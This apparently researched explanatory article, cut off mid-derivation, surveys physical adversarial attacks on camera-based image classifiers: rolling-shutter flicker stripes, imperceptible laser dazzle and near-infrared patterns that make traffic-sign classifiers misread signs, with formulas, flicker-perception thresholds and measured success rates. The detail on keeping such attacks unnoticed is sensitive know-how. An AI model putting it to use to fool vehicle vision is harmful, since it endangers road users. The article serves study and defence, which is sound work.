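# Adversarial attacks that exploit camera hardware, and why they are hard to reproduce on other cameras

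## How a camera records light row by row

Computer vision software interprets images, for example by naming the object in a photograph or finding the pedestrians in the view from a car. Most of it now uses neural networks, which learn the task from large numbers of labelled pictures. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make such a network give a wrong answer. Since 2020, some researchers have made those changes through the camera, using a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice. Most cameras record an image one row of pixels after another, so the flicker appears in the image as stripes, which can change the network's answer. The stripes vary from camera to camera because cameras differ in how fast they step through the rows and in how long each row collects light.

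### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misreads it, though a person usually would not. The idea predates image networks, and NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, traces it to attacks on spam filters in 2004 and some earlier theory. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to make these examples, by calculating which change to the input would push the model's output furthest towards a mistake.

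As Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, write the problem, the attacker starts from an image $x$ that a classifier $f$ labels correctly and looks for the smallest perturbation $\eta$ such that

$$f(x+\eta) \neq f(x).$$

That is an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer $k$, so that $f(x+\eta)=k$. "Smallest" usually refers to the number of changed pixels or the size of the change, as a stand-in for what a person would notice. *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2020) points out that flicker removes the need to keep the change small. The stripes can be as strong as the lamp allows because people in the room can't see them, although they are plainly visible in the recorded image.

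Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. White-box access means full knowledge of the model's internals, and black-box access means little or none. Papers on camera attacks use "black-box" inconsistently. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an attacker who has a copy of the network and can run test inputs on it. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) uses it for an attacker who gets no feedback from the victim, which makes the attack much harder.

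Someone who can edit an image's pixels already has access to the system and probably has simpler ways to do harm. A physical adversarial example works without that access. Guesmi and colleagues describe an attacker who controls only the system's surroundings and cannot touch its sensors or data. Early examples described by NIST include printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that misled a road sign classifier. Such a perturbation has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting that the attacker does not choose.

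### Where the subject begins and ends

Adversarial eyeglass frames and stickers are physical patterns that people can see and that any camera with enough resolution will record. An attack on camera hardware depends on how a particular sensor collects light, and in what order, and the perturbation may exist only in the recording. This difference suggests a fairly clean test, which is to record the same scene from the same place with the same lens but a different sensor or different timing. If the perturbation survives unchanged, the attack does not exploit camera hardware.

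A sticker on the lens is outside the scope here, because a new sensor behind that lens would record the same overlay. The published version is a translucent printed pattern, which *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes as overlaying the same artefact on every frame. The paper's own attack is a closer case. It scratches the lens or its cover so that a compact bright source, such as a headlight, throws a streak across the image. On a driving dataset, models that judge distance from a single image then placed vehicles up to 32% too near or up to 36% too far. Scratches are still outside the scope, because the streak forms in the glass regardless of the order in which the sensor reads its rows. They share one difficulty with stripe attacks, which is that the attacker designs the scratch from approximate knowledge of the victim camera's focal length, aperture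 and sensor size.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists one that projects textures onto traffic signs. A steady projection is just another visible pattern. A projector would exploit the camera's row-by-row recording only if its light changed quickly enough to fall differently on different rows.

Dazzling, where someone points a strong steady light at the lens until the sensor saturates, is a borderline case because it exploits a hardware property that every sensor has. Köhler and colleagues aimed a flickering laser at seven cameras that read their rows in sequence and at one that exposes all its rows together. Only the seven sequential cameras recorded stripes, and the researchers note that on the other kind of sensor the attack amounts to simple blinding. Since a stripe attack reduces to dazzling without row-by-row timing, dazzling is best used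 as a baseline for comparison.

An attacker who alters the firmware, the software that runs inside the camera, could put stripes or anything else into the image without using light. The definition of Guesmi and colleagues excludes this because the attacker tampers with the data path rather than the camera's surroundings, and He and colleagues explicitly rule it out of their threat model. The survey of embodied AI describes a similar attack, which intercepts camera data before the operating system handles it. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, likewise distinguish attacks by timed light from attacks that tamper with the sensor interface or the processing settings. Altering firmware, intercepting data and tampering with the interface or settings are all computer intrusions, and the defenses against them are those of ordinary computer security.

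Some attacks on cameras don't use light. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) covers attacks that disturb the sensor with electromagnetic interference, and mentions others that use sound to disrupt the image stabilizer. Both kinds depend on the camera's hardware, because they act on circuits or moving parts that a different camera might lack.

This boundary does not match some published classifications. He et al. classify attacks by where the attacker intervenes, which groups rolling-shutter stripes with projector attacks as active optical attacks. Classifying attacks by the camera property they rely on is more useful for explaining why a result does not carry over to another camera.

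### From the lens to the model

After the lens, light passes through a mosaic of colour filters, one over each pixel. Most modern sensors use the Bayer pattern of red, green and blue filters, according to *ISP meets Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of image processing. Under each filter, a photodiode converts the light into electric charge. Each pixel therefore measures only one colour, but the filters don't separate colours completely. Sayles and colleagues note that red light from a lamp also raises the green and blue values.

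Photodiodes collect charge continuously, so a camera with an electronic shutter starts an exposure by clearing the charge from a row of pixels and ends it by reading out the charge that has built up since. The interval between the two is the exposure time. Auto-exposure normally sets this time by measuring the brightness of the scene, lengthening the exposure in dim surroundings and shortening it in bright ones. One surveillance camera that Köhler and colleagues tested outdoors set its exposure time to 32 microseconds on a sunny day and 200 on a cloudy one.

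The camera can also adjust its gain, the factor by which it amplifies the signal. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes gain as a setting that depends on the brightness of the scene, the desired exposure time and the aperture. Within limits, the camera can trade gain for exposure time and keep the overall brightness of a picture the same. The trade does change the stripes, because gain multiplies bright and dark rows by the same factor, whereas a longer exposure blends them.

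*Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) states that, for a given exposure, the raw values are linear in the light that fell on the sensor, so twice the light gives twice the value. Most of the mathematics relies on this property.

The image signal processor (ISP) is the hardware and software that then turn raw readings into a finished picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists its usual steps. Demosaicing fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours. Denoising, white balance, gamma correction and colour transformation follow, and some cameras also merge several exposures into one image at this stage. Gamma correction matters most for stripes because it compresses the brightness scale, so pixel values are no longer proportional to light. In their simulations, Sayles and colleagues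 used scenes with an average pixel value of 85 under room light and 160 with the attacker's lamp fully on. The pixel value slightly less than doubles, but with the standard exponent of 2.2, a uniform surface would need about four times the light to go from 85 to 160. The simulated lamp therefore contributed roughly three times as much light as the room.

Outsiders can seldom check what a given ISP does. Domeke and colleagues describe many of these pipelines as proprietary and unstandardised, so in practice they are black boxes between the sensor and the application. Chen and colleagues add that manufacturers design the ISP separately from the vision model that uses its output, and that the resulting image often suits the model poorly even without an attack.

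Finally, software shrinks the picture to the size the model accepts. Sayles and colleagues took phone photos with 3,024 rows and worked with images of 252 rows, so twelve sensor rows became one. They then shrank the images slightly more for the classifier. A stripe only a few sensor rows high may not reach the model.

### Global and rolling shutters

A global shutter exposes all pixels over the same interval, so the sensor must store each pixel's charge until it is read out. CCD sensors, the older type, have this storage built in. CMOS sensors, which are cheaper, generally do not, so manufacturers have to add memory to give them a global shutter. A global shutter is the obvious hardware defence against stripes, but the added memory makes it expensive.

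A rolling shutter does not need the storage because it reads out one row at a time and staggers the exposures to match. Each row starts collecting light slightly later than the one before, and all rows collect light for the same length of time. Šmíd and Matas (2019), in *Rolling Shutter Camera Synchronization with Sub-millisecond Accuracy*, cite an industry forecast that 97% of the image sensors shipped in 2015 would be CMOS, and most CMOS sensors have rolling shutters.

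The row time is the delay between the start of one row and the start of the next. Sayles and colleagues give about 10 microseconds for their phone, a Samsung Galaxy S7, so its camera takes about 30 milliseconds to record all 3,024 rows. Köhler and colleagues estimated 18.5 microseconds for the surveillance camera and 46.3 for a webcam.

These estimates are uncertain. They usually come from dividing the duration of a frame by the number of rows, and the number on the specification sheet may be too low. Sensors have extra rows that never appear in the picture. Šmíd and Matas explain that manufacturers use a hidden border of pixels to calibrate black and to avoid errors at the edges. The surveillance camera delivered 1,080 rows, but so many stripes went missing between frames that Köhler and colleagues concluded it was scanning 2,160. Without that correction, their estimate would have been twice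 as long. The webcam figure fits 720 rows at 30 frames a second, although the study lists the camera at 1,080 rows, so presumably the camera ran at a lower resolution for the measurement. The usual method also overestimates the row time if the camera pauses between frames, a gap that Guo and colleagues allow for.

*Deep Learning for Camera Calibration and Beyond* (2023) describes a rolling-shutter image as a stack of rows, each taken from a different global-shutter image in a rapid series. If nothing changes during the series, the rows fit together into an ordinary photograph.

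When the camera or an object moves, different rows record the scene in different positions. *Geometric Models of Rolling-Shutter Cameras* (Geyer, Meingast and Sastry, 2005) showed how the straight lines of a checkerboard bend when the camera rotates in front of it. Most research on correcting rolling-shutter images has dealt with motion, the more familiar distortion. When the light changes, objects stay in place but the rows differ in brightness, which Sayles and colleagues call radiometric distortion. *Towards High-Frequency Tracking and Fast Edge-Aware Optimization* (2023) illustrates both, with a plucked string that appears to split and a room whose lights went out during the exposure, leaving the image half bright and half dark.

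Šmíd and Matas looked for photographers' flashes in video of an ice hockey match from four cameras. A flash lasts around a millisecond and a frame at 25 frames a second lasts 40 milliseconds, so each flash brightened only a band of rows. The upper edge of the band shows when the flash fired. They matched these edges across the four recordings to align them to within about half a millisecond.

In one of their frames, the band ran from row 950 to row 1,700, far taller than one might expect from a one-millisecond flash. A flash reaches every row that is collecting light while it fires, so the band's height in rows is roughly the flash duration plus the exposure time, divided by the row time. Only the two cameras with 2,160 rows could have recorded a row 1,700, and their row time is at most 18.5 microseconds, so the band spans up to 14 milliseconds, nearly all of it exposure time.

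A light that flickers repeatedly leaves repeated bands in a photograph. These bands appear in photographs of screens because many displays control their brightness by switching the light on and off rapidly. *RIFLE* (2025) presents a method for removing the bands from phone pictures and distinguishes them from moiré, a wavy pattern that also spoils photographs of screens. Moiré comes from the overlap of the display's and the sensor's pixel grids, while the bands come from a mismatch in timing between the display's flicker and the camera's row-by-row recording.

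Engineers used this effect well before anyone used it to attack a classifier. A blinking lamp can send data to a camera, encoded in the bands. In *Visible Light Communication using Led-Based AR Markers for Robot Localization* (2026), a robot reads blinking markers to work out its location. The paper gives the height of a band as the number of image rows divided by the product of a time $T$ and twice the blinking frequency. It calls $T$ the exposure time, but the formula works only if $T$ is the time the camera takes to scan all the rows; a band is then as high as the number of rows scanned in half a flicker cycle. Sayles and colleagues also cite a 2017 system in which a lamp flickers to ruin photographs in places where photography is unwanted. Communication is easier than an attack in one respect, because the receiving camera cooperates and can collect the message over several frames, while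 an attacker may have only one frame.

### The image as a sum

The account so far fits into one equation, which Sayles and colleagues derived and Guo and colleagues later reused. Let $t_0$ be the moment at which the first row starts its exposure, $t_r$ the row time and $t_e$ the exposure time. Row $y$, counted from the top, starts at

$$t_y = t_0 + (y-1)\,t_r$$

and stops collecting light at $t_y+t_e$.

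Two sources light the scene. The ambient light has a constant intensity $\alpha$. The attacker's lamp has a maximum intensity $\beta$, and the signal $f(t)$, a number between 0 and 1 (no longer the classifier), gives the fraction of that maximum at time $t$. The illumination at any moment is therefore $\alpha+\beta f(t)$. How much of it reaches the pixel in column $x$ and row $y$ depends on the surface that the pixel looks at, and the model sums this up in a texture value $l(x,y)$. With a gain of $\rho$, the pixel value is the light collected over the row's exposure:

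$$i(x,y)=\rho\, l(x,y)\int_{t_y}^{t_y+t_e}\bigl(\alpha+\beta f(t)\bigr)\,dt.$$

Ambient light does not vary, so its share of the integral is $\alpha t_e$. For the lamp, let $g(y)$ be the average of the signal over the exposure of row $y$, with $s$ as the time since that row began to collect light:

$$g(y)=\frac{1}{t_e}\int_{0}^{t_e} f(t_y+s)\,ds.$$

Its share is then $\beta t_e\, g(y)$, and the pixel value splits into two images:

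$$i(x,y)=I_{amb}(x,y)+I_{sig}(x,y)\,g(y),$$

where $I_{amb}=\rho\, l\, t_e\, \alpha$ is the picture with the lamp off and $I_{sig}=\rho\, l\, t_e\, \beta$ is the picture with the lamp fully on and no other light.

The flicker affects the image only through $g(y)$, which has one value for each row, or three if the lamp varies its red, green and blue separately. A sticker can carry any pattern, but flicker can add only translucent stripes that follow the rows, so it cannot produce a dot or a vertical line.

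The formula needs one more symbol because the lamp and the camera run on separate clocks, so a frame can begin at any point in the lamp's cycle. Sayles and colleagues replace $g(y)$ with $g(y+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the phase offset in rows (the delay in seconds divided by the row time). Changing $\delta$ shifts the stripe pattern up or down the image. An object then lies under different stripes, and the model's output may change.

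The equation lets researchers simulate an attack from two photographs. Sayles and colleagues could not switch off the room light to photograph $I_{sig}$ alone, so they took one picture with the lamp off and one with it fully on, then subtracted the first from the second. The subtraction is valid only for values proportional to light, so their simulation undoes the gamma correction before combining the images and restores it afterwards.

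The equation also implicitly assumes that nothing moves during the frame, the ambient light is steady, and no pixel saturates. If room light has already saturated a pixel, that pixel cannot register the lamp. The texture value $l(x,y)$ in the second term applies only when the lamp lights the scene. Light that enters the lens directly does not reflect off the objects in view, so it requires a different second term.

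### How much flicker survives the exposure

Because $g(y)$ is an average, it flattens the signal, and a long exposure flattens it more. Sayles and colleagues describe this as a smoothing effect. The following calculation, which is an illustration and not taken from any of the studies, shows how large the effect is for a lamp whose brightness varies as a sine wave.

Let the lamp vary at frequency $F$, so that $f(t)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sin(2\pi F t)$. Averaging over the exposure of row $y$ gives

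$$g(y)=\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{\sin(\pi F t_e)}{\pi F t_e}\cdot\sin\bigl(2\pi F(t_y+t_e/2)\bigr).$$

The rows still trace out a sine wave, with its contrast multiplied by $|\sin(\pi F t_e)/(\pi F t_e)|$. For a lamp at 900 Hz and a row time of 10 microseconds, one cycle of the flicker covers 111 rows, and three common exposure settings give these values:

| Exposure time | Exposure measured in rows | Flicker cycles per exposure | Share of contrast that survives |
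|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 s | 50 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 1/750 s | 133 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| 1/250 s | 400 | 3.6 | 0.08 |

At an exposure of 1/2000 s, each row records less than half a cycle, so some rows collect mostly the bright phase and others mostly the dark one. At 1/250 s, each row records more than three cycles, so all rows collect nearly the same amount of light.

The stripes vanish at an exposure of exactly 1/900 s, because every row then captures one full cycle of the light, whenever its exposure starts. At somewhat longer exposures they return faintly, but reversed, so that a row whose exposure is centered on the light's brightest moment comes out darker than one centered on its dimmest. A modest change in exposure time can therefore erase or reverse a pattern as well as weaken it.

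The exposure blurs sharp edges first. A lamp that switches abruptly on and off at 900 Hz also contains a component at 2,700 Hz. At an exposure of 1/2000 s, only 21% of that component survives, so the stripes have soft borders. Even at that short exposure, neighbouring rows share 98% of their collecting time, and no flash, however brief, can light one row without also lighting the next. Köhler and colleagues reach the same conclusion for modern CMOS sensors in general.

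These shares count only the lamp's light, and ambient light makes the relative difference between rows smaller. If the lamp at full power is as bright as the ambient light, the brightest rows at 1/2000 s are 61% brighter than the darkest. The difference is 11% at 1/750 s and 6% at 1/250 s.

Resizing the image then averages the light a second time. If the software merges twelve rows into one by taking their mean, it blends light from moments spread over 120 microseconds. This would remove only about 2% of a 900 Hz pattern's remaining contrast, but half of a 5,000 Hz pattern's.

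## Light that cameras record and people do not see

The eye averages light over a much longer time than a row of pixels does, so a flickering lamp that leaves stripes in a photograph can look steady to the people in the room. Papers on camera attacks call both attacks with flickering light and attacks with infrared light "invisible", but the claim is stronger for infrared, which people can't see at all.

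An observer cannot tell a rapidly flickering lamp from a steady one of the same average brightness, but still sees the lamp and the light it throws on the scene. With an infrared lamp, the observer cannot tell whether it is on or off. The same is true of a visible-light lamp if its flashes are so short that their average brightness is too low to notice against the background.

### How fast is too fast to see

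Flicker fusion is the point at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Guo and colleagues cite 50 to 90 Hz as the limit of human perception and rely on it when they describe their LED's flicker as invisible. The figure is standard and holds for an evenly lit patch. The review *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* (2022) lists other factors that affect whether people notice flicker, including the flicker's depth, the light's size and position on the retina, and the ambient light.

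People can see faster flicker when the image contains an edge. Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015), in *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz*, showed ten people a projector image that alternated between two frames. When one frame was plain bright and the other plain dark, sensitivity to the flicker fell to zero near 65 Hz. When each frame was half bright and half dark, and the halves swapped places, every viewer saw artefacts above 200 Hz. The median viewer still saw them at 500 Hz, and several saw them above 800 Hz. Davis and his co-authors suspect this happens because rapid eye movements carry the edge across the retina. Blurring the edge weakened the effect, as would be expected if they are right, but they tested this on only two people.

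*Anomalous contrast as an adaptive violation of the Talbot-Plateau law* (2026) reports a similar gap. On the same equipment, viewers stopped seeing small solid squares flicker at just under 50 Hz, but they saw outline letters flicker up to about 250 Hz. Under the law in the title, light that flickers too fast for people to notice looks exactly as bright as steady light with the same average intensity.

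Neither experiment quite matches a lamp that lights a room. In the projector test, the bright and dark halves swapped, whereas a lamp brightens and dims the whole scene together, so the 500 Hz figure doesn't apply directly. The lamp itself is a bright spot against a darker background, which is closer to what other vision scientists have studied.

When the eyes jump from one point to another, the image of a flashing lamp sweeps across the retina and each flash lands in a different place. The viewer may see a trail of separate lights, called the phantom array. In *Saccadic eye movement speed is related to variations in phantom array effect*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured average peak speeds of about 350 to 450 degrees a second for these jumps. At 400 degrees a second, the eye turns 0.44 degrees during one cycle of a 900 Hz lamp, which is nearly the width of the full moon and easily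 enough to separate two flashes.

Kang and her co-authors used a tiny, very bright LED in a dark room. In each trial, participants compared a light that flickered at 1 to 11 kHz with one at 60 kHz and picked the one that left a trail. Guessing would score 50%, so the researchers counted a flicker as visible if participants scored at least 75%. On average, participants reached that score at frequencies up to 4 kHz when their eyes moved 15 degrees and up to 5 kHz when they moved 30. In the 30-degree test, the half whose eyes moved faster had a mean threshold of 9.4 kHz, against 5.3 kHz for the slower half. These averages overstate how well the general population sees flicker, because the researchers had already excluded the six recruits, out of 27, who saw no trail even at 1 kHz.

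Stanikunas, Bliumas and colleagues (2026) found lower limits in *Perisaccadic perception of flashing stimulus*. They asked 19 observers to count the dashes in the trail. Sixteen could do so at 1 kHz, ten at 1.6 kHz and three at 1.8 kHz. Observers counted about ten dashes on average, though the eye movement should have spread about 104 across the retina. The LED in the Kang experiment was more than a hundred times as bright, and noticing a trail is easier than counting its parts. These two differences probably explain much of the gap between the two studies' limits.

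Both teams worked in darkened rooms. Hibbard, Allen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* that the phantom array is easiest to see when it differs from the scene behind it, for example at night. Fewer people would notice it in daylight.

An attacker could make the light flicker faster so that people don't see it even when their eyes move, but the stripes in the camera image would then fade. By the sine-wave formula for exposure, a row that collects light for 1/2000 s keeps 13% of the contrast at 5,000 Hz and 6% at 11,000 Hz. Shorter exposures reduce this loss, but cameras usually use them when there is more ambient light.

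People can also notice the attack if its light has slow components. A signal that repeats once per frame usually has a component at the frame rate, often 30 Hz, which is slow enough for people to see easily. Partly for this reason, Guo and colleagues fill the gaps between their stripe patterns with more flicker.

### Flashes too short to notice

Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, tried to hide the light source as well as its flicker. They pointed a laser at the camera, as Köhler and colleagues had done without trying to hide theirs. The laser has to overwhelm the sensor while it is on but stay too dim on average for a person to notice.

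Let $d$ be the duty cycle (the fraction of time the source is on) and $e$ the irradiance (light power per unit area) that dazzles the camera. An eye that averages the flashes receives only $de$. In the camera, even the shortest pulse brightens a whole band of rows, as a photographer's flash does. On Stein and Stern's camera, the band was 37 rows high. A one-microsecond pulse leaves the same band as a two-microsecond pulse, as long as both saturate the pixels.

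For the eye, they compare the apparent brightness of the source, $L_s$, with that of the background, $L_b$. The source stays unseen while

$$\frac{L_s-L_b}{L_b}<C_{thr}.$$

They take the threshold contrast $C_{thr}$ for a very small source to be about 1, so the source must look less than twice as bright as the background. Its apparent brightness is

$$L_s = d\,e\cdot 683\,V\cdot S L_b^{T} g(\theta,A,p).$$

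The factor $683\,V$ converts physical power into brightness for the human eye at the laser's wavelength. The remaining terms describe how the eye scatters light from a source at an angle $\theta$, with $A$ for the viewer's age, $p$ for eye pigment, and $S$ and $T$ as constants of the eye model. Setting the contrast equal to its threshold gives the largest duty cycle that stays hidden:

$$d_{max}=\frac{L_b^{\,1-T}\,(C_{thr}+1)}{683\,e\,V\,S\,g(\theta,A,p)}.$$

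Flashes can be longer without people seeing them if the background is brighter or the viewer is further to the side. Stein and Stern calculate that viewers more than 10 degrees from the camera's optical axis would not see flashes with a duty cycle of 0.5% at any background brightness. In simulation, four pulses per frame at a duty cycle of 0.4% made the classifier fail in 90% of cases on average.

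Researchers placed a coffee mug in front of one laptop camera, with a red laser beside it. Four one-microsecond pulses per frame, a duty cycle of about 0.01%, made a standard image classifier mislabel the mug in 85% of 254 trials. Pulses of about 70 microseconds raised this to nearly 100%, but also raised the duty cycle to 0.85%. The researchers calculated that this widened the zone in which a viewer would notice the laser from 5 to 15 degrees around the axis.

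Stein and Stern did not test whether viewers could see the laser, and it may be easier to see than they calculated. They ran the mug experiment in the dark, where a faint source is easiest to see, but their formula allows the most laser light against a bright background. The formula's scattering term comes from research on glare, which normally measures the angle between the viewer's line of sight and the bright source. If their formula measures it the same way, it suits a person who looks past the laser at the mug. For someone who looked directly at the laser, the angle would be close to zero, and the formula would allow almost no light.

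The formula also assumes that the eye averages the pulses completely. Four pulses per frame at 30 frames a second make 120 pulses a second, which is above the usual fusion range. But the researchers time the pulses for their effect on the classifier, so the pulses will seldom be evenly spaced, and an uneven pattern that repeats every frame has a component at 30 Hz.

### Near-infrared light

People cannot see light with a wavelength longer than about 760 nanometres. Silicon responds to light up to about 1,100 nanometres, because a near-infrared photon has enough energy to free an electron in the crystal. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim et al., 2026) gives 780 to 1,000 nanometres as the near-infrared range that typical CMOS sensors detect. The colour filters over the pixels let much of this light through, in proportions that vary with the sensor, so it appears in the picture as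 red, purple or magenta.

Most cameras for ordinary photography have a filter in front of the sensor that blocks infrared light, which keeps the recorded colours close to what people see. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) write in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that car makers often leave this filter out because it adds cost, worsens vision in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. They name Tesla's Model 3 as a car without the filter, and Mercedes and the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye as makers of systems that remain sensitive to near-infrared.

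In their attack, an infrared lamp shines steadily through a transparent film printed with a pattern of small squares, casting the pattern onto a traffic sign. The attack doesn't use the rolling shutter, but it still exploits camera hardware, because only cameras that let infrared reach their sensors record the pattern. To choose the squares, the researchers repeatedly queried a classifier and kept changes that brought its output closer to the wrong answer they wanted. They averaged over simulated changes in angle, distance, brightness and alignment, a method called expectation over transformation.

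For the physical tests, the team lit the sign to about 1,000 lux and prepared ten patterns for each goal, such as making the classifier read one speed limit as another or a stop sign as a speed limit. Indoors, every pattern worked. Outdoors, nine of ten produced a chosen lower speed limit, eight of ten produced a chosen higher one, and all ten made the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. From a car moving at 10 or 30 km/h, between 80% and 99% of frames showed the intended effect, depending on the goal. These are high rates for a physical attack, but 1,000 lux is dim for the outdoors, and open shade on a clear day is often ten times brighter. In the team's simulations, success at turning speed signs into the lowest limit fell from 92% at 2,000 lux to 41% at 4,000.

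Most of these tests used a Raspberry Pi camera with a Sony IMX708 sensor and no infrared filter. Nine of ten patterns for one attack goal also worked indoors on a second camera, from Leopard Imaging, with an OnSemi AR023ZWDR sensor. Zimmer and colleagues expect other sensors to be vulnerable because silicon sensors are similarly sensitive to infrared light. That seems reasonable for unfiltered cameras, but the sensor's sensitivity would not matter if a filter blocked the light.

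Kühr and colleagues used a persistence-of-vision display, a spinning blade with infrared LEDs along its length. The blade turns too fast for the eye to follow, so with the LEDs off it looks almost transparent in front of a sign. With the LEDs on, an unfiltered camera records a bright disc or pair of sectors, provided that the exposure lasts for at least one rotation:

$$t_e \geq \frac{1}{f_{rot}},$$

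where $f_{rot}$ is the number of rotations per second. Stripe attacks need short exposures, and this one needs long ones. The 32 microseconds that a surveillance camera chose in the sun in Köhler and colleagues' tests would require more than 31,000 rotations a second. Kühr and colleagues accordingly limit the attack to dawn, dusk and night.

They trained two classifiers on German traffic signs and filmed a 30 cm display in front of real signs indoors. When it showed a full disc, the classifiers misread these shares of frames:

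| Sign and classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, ConvNeXt small | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h sign, ResNet-50 | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| 30 km/h sign, ConvNeXt small | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

With the LEDs off, both classifiers classified every frame correctly. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack, and the most common was "no vehicles". The attack was often weakest at close range, where the sign fills more of the image. Of ten other models tested on the stop sign, seven made no errors at 5 metres. When the display covered the letter S instead of the best spot found in a simulation, neither classifier misclassified more than 1.5% of frames at 5 metres.

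A driving test in an indoor car park, at up to 10 km/h, used a 15 cm display on the 30 km/h sign. Five of seven models misread at least 58% of frames in every run, and the other two misread between 23% and 64%.

These tests used another unfiltered IMX708. Kühr and colleagues then compared that sensor with and without an infrared-blocking filter. Without the filter, both classifiers misread every frame. With it, the display disappeared from the picture and both classifiers read every frame correctly. The sensor model alone therefore doesn't determine whether a camera is vulnerable, and a difference in filters is one reason an attack can fail on another camera.

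The team also built a display in visible colours. Blue, cyan and magenta discs on the stop sign fooled the classifier in every frame at all four distances, but red, green and yellow discs were much less effective. A disc can therefore mislead a classifier without infrared, which hides the disc from people.

### Where "invisible" breaks down

The LED in Guo and colleagues' attack is visible to anyone who looks at the sign, so "inconspicuous" describes it better than "invisible". They argue that it passes for an ordinary lamp. Even someone who noticed a phantom array might think nothing of it, because ordinary lights flicker too. *A flashing light may not be that flashy* (2022), a review of flicker perception in animals, notes that some ordinary lamps flicker at 100 Hz and dimmed LEDs commonly flicker at 100 to 400 Hz. Hibbard and colleagues say that many car lights flicker at 200 Hz. But how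 suspicious a lamp looks also depends on its surroundings, and a new light aimed at a road sign by day is odd whether or not it flickers.

Colour can also make an attack visible to people. If an attacker gives the red, green and blue parts of a lamp different signals, the eye averages each of them. A lamp with red on for 60% of the time and green and blue on for 40% looks steadily pink, and faster flickering won't remove the tint. For the lamp to look white, the three averages have to match the balance of white light, which rules out some stripe patterns. Human sensitivity to infrared fades gradually beyond 760 nanometres, so a strong source just past that point may look dull red to someone who looks straight into it.

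A moving observer can see light that a still observer would miss. A driver who passes a lamp 5 metres away at 10 metres a second, with eyes fixed ahead, sees it sweep by at up to 115 degrees a second. This is slower than an eye movement, so a flickering lamp leaves a trail of images that lie closer together, but drivers also move their eyes constantly. Moving objects under a flickering lamp can appear to jump from place to place. This is called the stroboscopic effect, and the 2022 review of flickering light cites reports of it above 1,000 Hz. An observer who crosses the axis of Stein and Stern's camera passes through the zone where their formula predicts that the laser is visible.

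A bystander's phone may reveal fast flicker by also recording the stripes, though a long exposure would make them faint. A laser aimed at another camera's lens will cause stripes in the phone's picture only if enough of its light also reaches the phone. In an infrared attack, a phone with a good blocking filter records the same clean sign that its owner sees.

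## Lighting a scene to fool an image classifier

Stripes chosen at random may confuse a classifier, but they are unlikely to produce a particular wrong answer. Sayles and colleagues calculated how a lamp should flicker to produce a chosen label, so that a photograph of a coffee mug, for instance, was classified as "perfume". They attacked ResNet-101, a neural network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They called it state of the art in 2020, but it is now a historical model. They had white-box access to the network and knew the camera's row time and exposure time.

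### The signal as an optimisation problem

The unknown is the light signal $f(t)$. To search for it by computer, the researchers replaced it with a list $\hat f$ of brightness values between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), each lasting one row time. Finer steps would gain almost nothing, because changes within a row time reach the same rows and average out. For a picture with $h$ rows, the list needs

$$l=h+\left\lceil \frac{t_e}{t_r}\right\rceil$$

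values per colour to last from the start of the first row's exposure to the end of the last row's. Then the signal repeats.

This gives the attacker few values to choose. The researchers worked with the image shrunk to 252 rows, so they held each value for 120 microseconds. At an exposure of 1/2000 s, the formula gives 257 values each for red, green and blue, or 771 in all. Someone who could edit the 252 by 252 image directly could choose 190,512 values.

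The best signal is the one that solves

$$\min_{\hat f}\;\mathbb{E}_{C,T,\delta}\Bigl[J\bigl(M(C(I_{fin})),k\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad I_{fin}=T(I_{amb})+T(I_{sig})\,g(y+\delta).$$

The second formula is the image-formation equation with one addition, $T$, for changes in viewpoint and lighting. $C$ stands for errors in colour, $M$ is the classifier and $k$ is the target class. The loss $J$ measures how far the classifier's output is from the target. Sayles and colleagues used cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the classifier gives to the target. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. The attacker minimises the average loss, written with $\mathbb{E}$, over many viewpoints, colour errors and phase offsets.

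The search starts from a random signal. At each step, the computer simulates the picture, calculates the loss, works out how a slight increase in each value of the signal would change the loss, and adjusts the values to reduce it. This method, called gradient descent, works only if every stage between the lamp and the loss is differentiable, meaning that the computer can calculate the effect of a tiny change. Neural networks already meet this condition, and the researchers contributed a differentiable model of the camera, including the rolling shutter and gamma correction.

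A simplified case, with one colour and no gamma correction, shows what the model adds. If an exposure spans $n$ values of the signal, then $g(y)$ is the mean of $\hat f_y,\dots,\hat f_{y+n-1}$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \hat f_j}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y=j-n+1}^{j}\;\sum_{x}\frac{\partial J}{\partial i(x,y)}\,I_{sig}(x,y).$$

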